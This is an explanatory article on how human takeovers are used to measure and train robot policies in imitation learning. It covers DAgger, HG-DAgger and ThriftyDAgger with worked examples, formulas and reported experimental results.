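# Human interventions as a measure and a training signal, from robot learning to language-model agents

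## Why robots are trained by correcting them as they act

In interactive robot learning, a person trains a robot by watching it work and taking control when it goes wrong. Engineers have used this method on robot arms, small drones and cars, mostly for tasks that people can easily do or judge but can't readily program. Each time the person takes control is called an intervention, and the person watching is called the supervisor.

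*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical set-up. A robot arm with seven joints has to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. A program turns images from two cameras near the gripper into ten motion commands a second, for at most 50 commands (five seconds) per attempt. A person sits by with a 3D mouse, a hand controller for steering the arm. Touching the mouse takes control away from the program, and letting go gives it back. If the peg drifts to the wrong side of the hole, the operator might grip the mouse at the 30th command, steer for 12 commands until the peg is over the hole again, and let go. The program then issues the last nine commands alone.

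Roboticists call an intervention a takeover when the supervisor also performs the next actions, and they use each takeover in two ways. First, they count it, either as one intervention in an attempt or by the share of steps under human control. If a human controls 12 of 50 steps, the intervention rate is 24 per cent. If that rate falls over the following days, the robot appears to need less watching. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, similarly define a robot's autonomy as the extent to which its work depends on human assistance, though they warn that withholding help the robot needs can compromise safety or leave the task undone. Second, roboticists add the takeover to the training data to make further takeovers less likely. Training therefore aims to reduce the same count that people use to judge the robot's competence.

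### Copying demonstrations

The robot's policy is the program, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. In the peg task, an action is one motion command. The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the arm, the peg and the hole are and whether they touch. The cameras capture only part of the state. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its length in steps is the horizon, usually written T.

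Reinforcement learning is one way to train a policy. A designer assigns a number, the reward, to what happens at each step, and the algorithm tries actions and shifts the policy towards those that bring more reward over the whole episode. For the peg, the designer could set the reward to 1 when the peg is in and 0 otherwise, but the robot would get no guidance until it succeeded by luck. For other tasks, even a reward this simple is hard to program. Luo and colleagues also had their arm unfold a piece of cloth, and they call a programmed reward for that task very challenging to specify.

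Imitation learning does not use a reward. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, an expert performs the task several times, a computer records each state and the action the expert took there, and ordinary supervised learning fits a policy to these pairs. The method is easy to run, but supervised learning assumes that the learner's outputs do not affect its later inputs. This is true of a spam filter, since misjudging one message does not change the next one to arrive, but a robot that moves its arm slightly wrong will see a different picture a tenth of a second later.

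*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in a small drone that steered between trees using a single camera. The human pilot avoided trees early, so most of the recorded flying was straight, with trees off to the side. The policy trained to copy the pilot was a little worse and sometimes ended up close to a tree and heading straight at it. The pilot had never been in that position, so the recordings contained no example of the hard turn needed to avoid the tree, and more training on the same recordings could not teach it.

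The gap between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it acts is called distribution shift. It grows as the policy acts, because a small error leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the policy is more likely to err again and move even further from the training data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let each step of the task cost something between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over an episode of T steps. Let ε be the chance that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

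J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The extra term contains T² because the policy has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and after one mistake it may spend the rest of the episode in unfamiliar states, adding up to T to the total cost. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra term is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is already the maximum cost of a 100-step episode. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any outcome for a policy that agrees with the expert 99 times in 100.

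That is a worst case, though not an idle one, since problems exist where the cost really does grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time and its own last output is the input for the next. It errs with probability ε when the previous item is correct. Over T items the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε).

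For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with one for a program whose mistakes don't affect later steps.

### DAgger

If the trouble is that the expert never visits the states where the learner ends up, the natural remedy is to go to those states and ask the expert what to do. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, does this in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm fits a first policy to the recording.
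2. The policy runs, makes its own mistakes, and the computer stores every state it passes through.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a fresh policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that does best on a validation test is the result.

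In an optional variant, the expert controls the robot on a fraction of the steps, and this fraction shrinks each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that no later policy will reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so steering errors end in a fall. A human supplied the correct steering for about one lap of data per round. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so its demonstrations did not cover this situation. DAgger taught the player what to do there by collecting the expert's labels when it was stuck.

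The guarantee improves accordingly. For DAgger the extra cost over the expert is at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T. Taking u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the main term is 1, against 100 for cloning. The comparison flatters DAgger somewhat, because the symbols carry conditions:

- The ε here is a different quantity. It is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, over all the states that the successive learners visited. Those include awkward states that follow from earlier mistakes, and 1 per cent may be harder to reach there than on the expert's own tidy path.
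- The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert acts from then on. It stays small where an expert can recover within a few steps. Where a single slip is irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.
- The proof needs a strongly convex loss function, which regularised linear models have and neural networks generally lack. It also needs a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT, with unlimited data in each.

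Another condition is that an expert must supply a correct label in every state the learner reaches. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internals, so it could easily label every state.

### Labelling without control

People find it hard to label the correct action while a policy is in control. In the forest experiments, the pilot held a joystick while the policy flew the drone, and the computer recorded his inputs but did not use them to steer. Ross and colleagues report that the pilot could easily choose left or right but struggled to judge how far to turn. Because the drone did not respond to him, he tended to turn too much. His labels were also late, since he needed time to notice and react when the drone swung towards a tree. The team added a line on the screen to show roughly where the current joystick position would take the drone, and let the pilot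 label the video afterwards at a third of real speed.

The team also departed from pure DAgger, which would need labels from the moments before and during a crash. To protect the drone, the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing. In indoor tests with plastic trees, the team plotted the share of trials in which the pilot had to intervene after each training round. After the third round, he no longer had to. The team was therefore already measuring interventions during training in 2012, but it trained the policy on the pilot's joystick labels and ignored the fact that he had stepped in.

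Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain why slow video only partly helps. People steer by turning the wheel, feeling the car respond and adjusting, and they steer less well without that response. In the variant where the expert and the policy share the steps, control switches between them many times a second, and the vehicle seems to lag behind the driver's hands. Drivers and pilots tend to over-correct when they sense that they have lost authority, and over time they change their habits to suit the vehicle. The labels then record how people behave in a confusing experiment rather than the behavior the policy was meant to learn.

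In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten people each teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster on a table, once by driving the robot themselves and once by labelling its attempts afterwards, as in DAgger. With 60 trajectories of data, policies trained on the demonstrations succeeded 60 per cent of the time, and those trained on the after-the-fact labels succeeded 40 per cent of the time. The study was small and covered only one task, but the gap was statistically significant and the opposite of what the theory predicts.

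In their simulations on 100 random grid mazes, DAgger did not always beat cloning, even with a flawless artificial expert. It did better when the policy was a simple linear model, but the two did equally well when the policy was a deep decision tree that could represent the expert exactly. The arithmetic above suggests a reason. A model flexible enough to reduce ε to 0.0001 faces an extra cost of at most 1 over 100 steps, even if that cost grows with the square of the number of steps. But reaching such a low error takes a great deal of data, and real robots often start with little. Luo's peg-inserting arm began with five demonstrations, none of them very good. For such robots, the learner's own mistakes remain the best guide to what is missing from the data, but a person still has to supply good actions at those points. HG-DAgger, proposed by Kelly's group, collects these actions by letting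 the person take control of the robot and keep it until the robot is safe.

### What an intervention contains

When people can take control at any time, the record of an episode shows when they chose to intervene as well as the actions they corrected. In the peg example, the operator left the program alone for 29 steps, took over at the 30th, steered for 12, and left it alone for the last nine. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, was among the first papers to treat all of this as evidence.

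The timing of the takeover shows roughly when the policy went wrong: the person reached for the mouse because of something it did at step 29 or shortly before. This signal can be reliable even when the person's correction is poor, because noticing a mistake is usually easier than fixing it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations.

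The human's 12 steps of steering show the robot how to recover. They are demonstrations like those used in cloning, except that they start from a state the robot reached through its own actions, which ordinary demonstrations don't cover.

Spencer's group interpreted the 38 steps without an intervention as weak approval. The robot may not have done what the operator would have done, but it did well enough to be left alone. This interpretation depends on the operator paying attention and stepping in as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region.

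Methods differ mainly in how much of this record they use. Behavioral cloning has no interventions to use. Pure DAgger has a label for every step, but the human never takes control, so it can't learn from the timing of a takeover. HG-DAgger trains on the 12 human steps and discards the other 38. Spencer and colleagues object that a policy trained this way learns to recover from trouble without learning to avoid it. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, learns a cost for each action in each state, with a constraint for each part of the record. Actions from the undisturbed stretch must cost less than a fixed threshold, and those from the last moments before the takeover, perhaps steps 27 to 29, must cost more. During the human's steps, the human's action must cost less than any alternative. On a driving task, the method needed only about one minute of expert control to learn to avoid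 collisions.

*MILE* (2025) also keeps the steps with and without interventions, and it trains the policy together with an explicit model of how interventions come about. RLIF instead builds its entire training signal from the timing of takeovers, with a reward of −1 on the step before a takeover and 0 on every other step. The human's actions stay in the data as experience, but the policy isn't trained to copy them. Another group of methods keeps a reward for the task itself and uses takeovers to speed up learning, often by storing the human's steps alongside the robot's and making little use of when the takeovers began.

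How well these methods can work depends on how people intervene, and for years researchers mostly relied on assumptions about that. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm through 24 training runs on three tasks. People tended to take over after progress had stalled or slipped back for a while. On average, the single action just before a takeover looked hardly worse than actions that nobody interrupted. A takeover therefore gives information about a stretch of behavior, and a method that assigns blame only to the action just before it may pick the wrong one. The corrections were also worse than the demonstrations people give when they perform the task from the start, which matters for methods that copy the corrections. Eight people in a simulator cannot settle how a driver or a factory operator behaves, but the study weakens the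 assumption that people take over promptly and show the robot the best thing to do.

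## HG-DAgger: the human decides when to take over

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, keeps DAgger's rounds of collecting data and retraining. When DAgger shares control between the expert and the policy, it chooses one of them at each step by a weighted coin toss. Kelly and colleagues instead let the human expert decide when to take control and when to give it back.

### The algorithm

Training goes as follows:

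1. A person performs the task without the policy, and behavioral cloning fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The policy runs while the person, now the supervisor, watches. If the robot gets into a situation that the supervisor judges unsafe, the supervisor takes control, steers it back to a safe and stable state, and returns control to the policy.
3. The computer stores the observations and the supervisor's actions, but only for the steps under human control.
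4. After several runs, the algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds.

Kelly's group describes the supervisor as a gating function, g. Let the permitted set P contain every state x that the supervisor considers safe. Then g(x) is 0 inside P and 1 outside it, and the robot's action is

g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o),

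where π_H is the human's way of acting, π_N is the learned policy and o is what the policy observes. Since g is always 0 or 1, the formula switches between the two and never blends them. The human's action depends on the full state x and the policy's only on o, because a driver notices much that the sensors miss.

The method is appealing in large part because nobody has to write P down. P exists only in the supervisor's judgement, and the takeovers reveal parts of it. The formula simplifies how people behave by making a takeover depend on the current state alone, whereas the people Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded reacted to a stretch of stalled progress.

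The final dataset combines ordinary demonstrations, which show how to do the task, with recoveries, which show how to get back to it.

### A risk threshold from the takeovers

Kelly's group also used the takeovers to estimate where the finished policy would be risky. Their policy was an ensemble, meaning several neural networks trained for the same task. The networks' answers tend to be similar in situations that the training data cover well and to differ more elsewhere. The team called the size of this difference "doubt". They calculated it by squaring the variance of the networks' answers for each output, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, doubt is 0.05.

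An earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, let the policy act only while its doubt was below a threshold, but gave no way to choose the threshold. HG-DAgger derives one from the supervisor's takeovers. It logs the policy's doubt at each takeover and, after training, sets the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of the log. It leaves out the earlier entries because they come from poor policies that differ a good deal from the final one.

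The team used the threshold only to assess the finished policy. They suggested that a later system might switch to a more cautious program whenever doubt exceeded the threshold.

Doubt measures how unfamiliar a situation is, not how dangerous it is. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give two examples from a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the human supervisor saw a need to intervene, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold. On a curve that a more proficient policy was handling correctly, the disagreement exceeded the threshold. They used a preset threshold rather than one averaged from takeovers, but no single threshold would have fixed both errors, since one low enough to catch the sudden turn would still have flagged the curve.

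### The driving experiments

Kelly's group tested the method on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars roughly every 30 metres, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy had to weave between them. It received its own car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. It returned a steering angle and a speed.

HG-DAgger and DAgger started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human labels, and went through five more rounds of 2,000 labels each. The team compared both with cloning on the same number of labels. In simulation, they tested every policy on the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the coin toss gave the policy control of more steps. The team suspected that the driver had begun to feel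 a lag in the steering and was giving worse labels, but they did not test this directly.

They then tested the doubt threshold by starting the simulated car close to obstacles, moving at 4 to 5 metres a second and up to 15 degrees off course. The policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre from starting points with doubt below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures from those above it. Departures also lasted more than twice as long from the high-doubt starts. The threshold therefore distinguished safer starting points from riskier ones even when they looked much alike.

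The on-road test used a real car and simulated obstacles. One person drove with a second steering wheel and set of pedals while a safety driver sat ready. Turning the wheel took control from the policy, and pressing a button gave it back. On five fixed obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and no road departures. The DAgger policy had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. The HG-DAgger policy's steering was also about 21 per cent closer to the human's than DAgger's was, by a standard measure of distance between distributions.

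Kelly's group warned that the small amount of on-car data limits the statistical significance of these results, and that they mainly show the method deserves further testing. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each covered only about a kilometre. If collisions were independent, a policy that averaged one per kilometre would still complete a given kilometre without any about 37 per cent of the time. The difference between one collision and none is therefore weak evidence, though the difference between six departures and none is stronger.

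The team logged takeovers during training, but they scored the finished policies by collisions and road departures per metre, not by interventions per hour.

### Corrections become scarce

The last round of HG-DAgger produced fewer than 2,000 labels because the policy could by then avoid unsafe situations without help. As the policy improves, the supervisor has to watch it for longer to collect the same number of labels for further training. If the supervisor controls 20 per cent of the steps, they have to watch 10,000 steps to collect 2,000 labels. At 2 per cent, they have to watch 100,000.

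The same thing happened with a two-armed robot that folds cardboard boxes, described in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026). Each round of correction produced 1 to 1.5 hours of data. Human corrections took up about 30 per cent of the first round and 15 per cent of the second. *RoboPrompt* (2026) tested a lighter form of human steering on three real tasks. Success rose from round to round, while the number of corrections fell or stayed about the same.

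Long tasks can delay the shortage of corrections. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports two rounds of corrections for a robot learning to fold a box and hang up a jacket. Average progress through the two tasks rose from 7 per cent to 51 per cent after the first round and 80 per cent after the second. Each round let the robot reach later stages of the task, where it made new mistakes for the supervisor to correct.

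These projects also cast doubt on HG-DAgger's rule of keeping only the human's steps. In *Pixel-UMI*, training on the interventions alone reached 70 per cent, ten points less than training on whole runs. The box-folding team also did better with a mixture that included the robot's own steps. They had recorded their demonstrations inside a cage and their corrections outside it, and a policy trained only on the corrections learned that irrelevant difference and performed worse.

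### Constant attention and quick reactions

As takeovers become rarer, the supervisor's job gets harder. *Underload on the Road*, which is about drivers of partially automated cars, summarises vigilance research going back to studies of radar operators in the 1940s. The decline in people's ability to notice rare events happens mostly within the first 15 minutes of watching, and it is more likely when the task demands little of them. Supervising a nearly competent policy is such a task. A missed error may damage the robot, and it leaves no correction to learn from.

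The need for constant attention also limits how many robots a person can supervise. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) raises this objection to HG-DAgger and proposes calling a person only when the force on the robot differs from what its model predicted.

Kelly's group says that the method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and react to danger. Research on drivers gives a sense of how quickly people take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers in which the average time was 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Kelly's simulated car starts at 4 to 5 metres a second, and at that speed it would cover 11 to 14 metres in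 2.72 seconds, nearly half the distance between obstacles. In the peg task, 27 of the 50 commands would have been sent in that time. Experiments on takeover time also often alert the driver, whereas an HG-DAgger supervisor has to notice the problem unprompted.

### What a late takeover leaves out

Spencer objects that HG-DAgger teaches a policy to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. This objection matters little if supervisors step in at the first sign of trouble, and more the later they take over.

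In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of late takeovers with a simulated humanoid. An expert program took over once the policy's recent errors added up to more than a set tolerance, so a higher tolerance delayed the takeover. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. The policy earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays, while the paper's count of early terminations rose from 2.1 to 6.7. The amount of correction was the same each time, so the drop came from the timing of the corrections.

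In the same study, people supervising a simulated car delayed taking over without being asked to. Sometimes they did not react in time, and sometimes they saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Zhu's group also expects people to wait longer as they come to trust an improving policy, which would make corrections both fewer and later.

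Their remedy is to have the supervisor rate how late each takeover was, from 1 to 4. The algorithm compares stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that did not, and learns from these comparisons which actions to avoid. On a simulated motorway, the car crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. Part of that gain came from extra unsupervised driving; without it, the figure was 50 per cent. Spencer's method, which also learns from the moments before a takeover but assumes that the supervisor takes over promptly, failed in every run. Treating the moments before a takeover as mistakes therefore helps only if the algorithm has some information about how long before the takeover the mistake occurred.

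Engineers who train on whole runs can use the simpler method of giving some actions more weight than others. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robot clothes-folding competition, gives human corrections the most weight in training and reduces the weight of the robot's own actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover. The policy then isn't trained to repeat the mistakes that led to the takeover, but it isn't trained to avoid them either.

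### HG-DAgger on a fleet of robots

HG-DAgger is still widely used. *BlenDAgger* (2026) lists extensions that change how the algorithm samples data, learn a correction on top of an existing policy, or replace the controls with a compliant interface. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues used HG-DAgger as one stage in training a fleet of up to 96 two-armed AgiBot robots. They first fitted a large pretrained policy to human demonstrations of each task, then ran HG-DAgger on between one and 16 robots that shared a policy. The later 96-robot run used no human corrections.

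The policy in this system plans 30 actions at a time, which is one second of movement, so each training example is a one-second chunk. The team kept a chunk only if a person had supplied every action in it. They also discarded chunks that start in the first moments of a takeover, because operators often hesitate or move abruptly just after grasping the controls. A three-second takeover has 90 actions and 61 possible starting points for a full chunk. Dropping the first ten would leave 51. A takeover shorter than a second usually contributes nothing. The team also left out the examples in each training batch that the policy fitted worst, though they acknowledged that a poor fit does not prove the human's action was wrong.

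Whether to discard the start of a takeover seems to depend on how people make their corrections. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) got its best results by sampling most densely just after an intervention began. Its policy learns an adjustment to a base policy, and the start of an intervention shows when to adjust and in which direction. Yu and colleagues did not report the separate effect of their filter.

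They tested each policy 120 times per task, without human intervention, on two robots that had not been used to collect training data. The table gives these success rates, along with the success of six human operators who did the same tasks by remote control.

| Task | Demonstrations only | After HG-DAgger | After learning from the fleet's own runs | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
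| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

HG-DAgger more than doubled the average success rate, to almost exactly the level of the human operators. The match may be partly coincidence, since the policies did better than people on some tasks and worse on others, but a method that copies people would be expected to perform roughly as well as they do. Teegavarapu's group noticed another drawback of copying. A supervisor may correct the robot towards a different solution from the one it is learning, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Either solution works, but a policy trained to copy both can fail to settle on one.

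Adding robots helped only up to a point. With a single robot, HG-DAgger made two of the policies much worse than they had been after the demonstrations. Success fell from 15.8 to 0.8 per cent on the charger task and from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent on the stool task. Yu's group suggests that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With four robots, success on both tasks rose well above its starting level. Eight robots did no better than four on either task, and with 16, success on the stool task fell back to 63.3 per cent. A shortage of human attention may explain this, though the data changed as well.

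The share of recorded frames under human control also fell here, from between 40 and 75 per cent in the HG-DAgger data, depending on the task, to between 2 and 21 per cent in data the team later collected for a rival method. The later data included failed attempts, which the team had excluded from the earlier set, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable.

For the last stage, Yu's group stopped collecting corrections. The robots acted on their own, and operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure, watched for safety and reset the scene. After a failure, the algorithm took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched the successful attempts for the most similar stretches. It then trained the policy more often on those stretches. In one working day, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone, and the success rate rose from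 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

Two other methods that started from the same HG-DAgger policies and kept using human corrections averaged 85 and 86 per cent over the five tasks. The comparison is uneven, because one of them learned on a single robot and the other had only one round of training. Learning without corrections also needed a large fleet. With eight robots, success at packing a phone fell to 70.8 per cent, below the HG-DAgger policy's rate, perhaps because they had not yet produced successful examples for all the ways the policy could fail.

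## ThriftyDAgger: the robot asks for help within a budget

With HG-DAgger, someone has to watch the robot all the time, even if it rarely needs help. Suppose ten robots each need a person to steer them for 5 per cent of their steps. The corrections would fill half of one person's time, but that person would also have to watch all ten robots, and would miss errors on the other nine while steering one. A company with a warehouse full of robots or a fleet of driverless taxis can't work this way. The supervisor also has to decide when to let go of the controls, by guessing how well the robot will cope on its own.

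Robot-gated methods automate these choices. At every step, a program calculates how much the robot needs help and calls a supervisor if the result crosses a threshold. The supervisor can do other work until then. If the program misses an error, though, there may be nobody watching to catch it.

### Predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed an early method of this kind, SafeDAgger. They trained one neural network to drive a car in a racing simulator and another, the safety policy, to predict whether the first network's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a fixed threshold. When it predicted a larger difference, the expert drove, and they added only those steps to the training data. Under this threshold, about a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe.

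A cloned policy drove poorly on its own but without fault when paired with the safety policy. The safety policy gave the expert control for about 7 per cent of the time on empty tracks and 11 per cent in traffic, and the expert's share fell over further rounds of training. The expert was a program with access to the simulator's internals, so the experiment did not test how people cope with sudden requests to take over.

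Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, objected that no single limit on the difference between the policy's action and the expert's suits a whole task. A small difference in steering can cause a crash near a wall, while a large one does no harm in open space. They let the policy act only if its action was close to the expert's and its doubt was low, measuring doubt by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. On a simulated pendulum, they found that testing only the difference from the expert let the policy act in scattered and often dangerous states where its action happened to match the expert's, while testing only doubt kept it near states it had trained on.

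Menda's group acknowledged that measuring a policy's doubt can miss bottlenecks, where even an expert has to pass close to failure every time. The policy may have trained on many examples of a bottleneck and still lack the precision to get through it.

### What a switch costs

When a robot asks for help, a person has to stop other work, take the controls and understand the situation before they can help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argued in *LazyDAgger* that these switches of control can be a greater burden than the corrections themselves, and that SafeDAgger causes too many.

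In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues define the supervisor burden as

B = C(L + I),

where C is the expected number of switches to human control per episode, L is the time lost in switching to the human and back, and I is the expected number of human actions per intervention. One action takes one timestep, so B is also in timesteps.

Suppose switching control to the supervisor and back takes 20 timesteps. If the supervisor takes over ten times for two actions each, the burden is 10 × (20 + 2) = 220. If the supervisor instead takes over twice for ten actions each, the robot still gets 20 corrective actions, but the burden is 2 × (20 + 10) = 60.

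The formula doesn't count the effort of watching the robot. This omission matters little for a robot-gated method, but it understates how much human effort HG-DAgger requires.

LazyDAgger reduces C by making each intervention longer. It uses SafeDAgger's prediction to decide when to ask for help. Once the person is in control, the computer can instead compare the person's actual action with the one the policy would have taken. It returns control only when the difference is well below the level that triggers a request, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth around a single threshold. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the person's actions so that the corrections cover a wider range of states.

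Hoque and colleagues tested the switching rules on a two-armed robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. A person helped when asked, but the policy did not learn from the help. The robot completed 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger's rule and 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's. Over the ten trials, LazyDAgger needed 43 human actions and 21 switches, counting both directions. SafeDAgger needed 34 human actions and 53 switches, often because it took back control before the person had finished the difficult part. LazyDAgger used 32 fewer switches and nine more actions, so its burden on the person was lower as long as one switch counted for more than 9/32, or about 0.28, of an action.

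### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger keeps the stricter rule for handing back control but changes the criteria for asking for help. Hoque and colleagues argue that disagreement is a poor guide to danger, for much the same reason as Menda's group. A gripper can take many paths through empty space but has little room for error when closing on an object. ThriftyDAgger uses novelty and risk instead of disagreement.

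ThriftyDAgger computes novelty, a version of doubt, by training five networks on different random samples of the human data. It takes the variance of the actions they output and averages it over the components of the action, such as sideways movement and rotation.

Risk covers the bottlenecks that novelty misses. Another network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted chance that the robot will complete the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Then

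Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

"Discounted" means that success counts for slightly less the later it comes. The discount factor was 0.9999 per step, so success after 100 steps still counts for 0.99. If the policy succeeds from some state 80 per cent of the time and takes 100 steps each time it succeeds, Q is about 0.79 and the risk is 0.21.

The network learns Q from pairs of successive states. If the task is complete in the first state, the training target is 1. Otherwise, the target is 0.9999 times the network's own estimate for the next state. Over many updates, the estimates spread backwards from successful endings to the states that lead to them. The data come from the human's steps and the robot's own attempts, including extra test runs without help. The estimate only has to separate risky states from the rest, which is easier than ranking every possible action, as reinforcement learning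 would require.

Unlike HG-DAgger, this requires a program that can recognise when the task is complete. The extra test runs also expose the robot to failures that nobody corrects.

The robot asks for help if either measure is too high:

Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s, π_r(s)) > β_h,

where π_r is the robot's policy. It takes back control only if two conditions hold together:

‖π_r(s) − π_h(s)‖² < δ_r and Risk(s, π_r(s)) < β_r,

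where π_h(s) is the human's action. The robot must therefore agree with the person about the next action and also have a good chance of finishing alone. The agreement matters partly because the risk estimate is only reliable in familiar states.

### Thresholds from a budget

These rules need four thresholds, but the user sets only one number, the budget α, which is the desired share of timesteps on which the robot requests an intervention. ThriftyDAgger calculates the thresholds from data and recalculates them after each episode.

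ThriftyDAgger sets β_h, the risk threshold for asking, to the (1 − α) quantile of risk over the states the robot has visited, and δ_h, the novelty threshold, to the same quantile of novelty. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a list falls, so the median is the 0.5 quantile.

Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 states and the budget is 1 per cent. The computer sorts the 1,000 risk values. The ten highest lie between 0.62 and 0.90, and the next is 0.60. The computer sets the threshold at 0.60, so the robot would have asked for help in exactly ten states. It sets the novelty threshold the same way. Because each test has its own 1 per cent, the robot could ask on 2 per cent of steps if the tests never flagged the same state.

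The robot resumes control only in a state whose estimated risk is below β_r, the median risk of the states it has visited. The limit on disagreement, δ_r, is the average difference between the policy's actions and the human's after training.

The budget limits how often interventions start but not how long they last. Hoque and colleagues justify this by assuming that the time a person takes to switch tasks, L, is much longer than the time they spend steering the robot in each intervention, I. Under that assumption, limiting the number of interventions, C, also limits the total burden on the person, B. Otherwise, a robot could stay within its budget and still take up a lot of someone's time.

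### Results on three tasks

In the main test, a simulated peg task, an arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a fixed cylinder. Both the grasp and the placement are bottlenecks. Every method started from 30 human demonstrations. The interactive methods then ran for 10,000 steps while a person gave corrections through a keyboard, and cloning received 15 extra demonstrations instead. ThriftyDAgger's budget was 1 per cent.

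The team also trained robots to stack blocks in simulation and to route a cable. In the cable task, a surgical robot had to lay a red cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only small camera images. The table gives each policy's autonomous success rate, which is how often it succeeded when nobody could help.

| Method | Peg task | Block stacking | Cable routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 52/100 | 12/15 |
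| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 56/100 | 10/15 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 40/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 3/100 | – |
| Behavioral cloning | 24/100 | 5/100 | 0/15 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 8/100 | – |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 31/100 | – |

On the peg task, removing either measure lowered success by 24 points, so each identified useful moments to ask for help that the other missed. The effect was stronger in block stacking, where success without novelty was hardly better than with behavior cloning.

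The case for ThriftyDAgger over HG-DAgger is weaker. ThriftyDAgger did clearly better on the peg task, but the person also supplied about twice as many actions per successful training episode as with HG-DAgger, and some of the gain may come from the additional data. HG-DAgger did slightly better on block stacking, and the difference on cable routing was two trials out of 15. Together, the results suggest that ThriftyDAgger trained policies about as good as HG-DAgger's without needing someone to watch throughout, which was its purpose.

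SafeDAgger might have done better in the comparison with a threshold chosen for the peg task. The team used one that Zhang and Cho had found to work for driving. However, one advantage of ThriftyDAgger is that it doesn't need this tuning.

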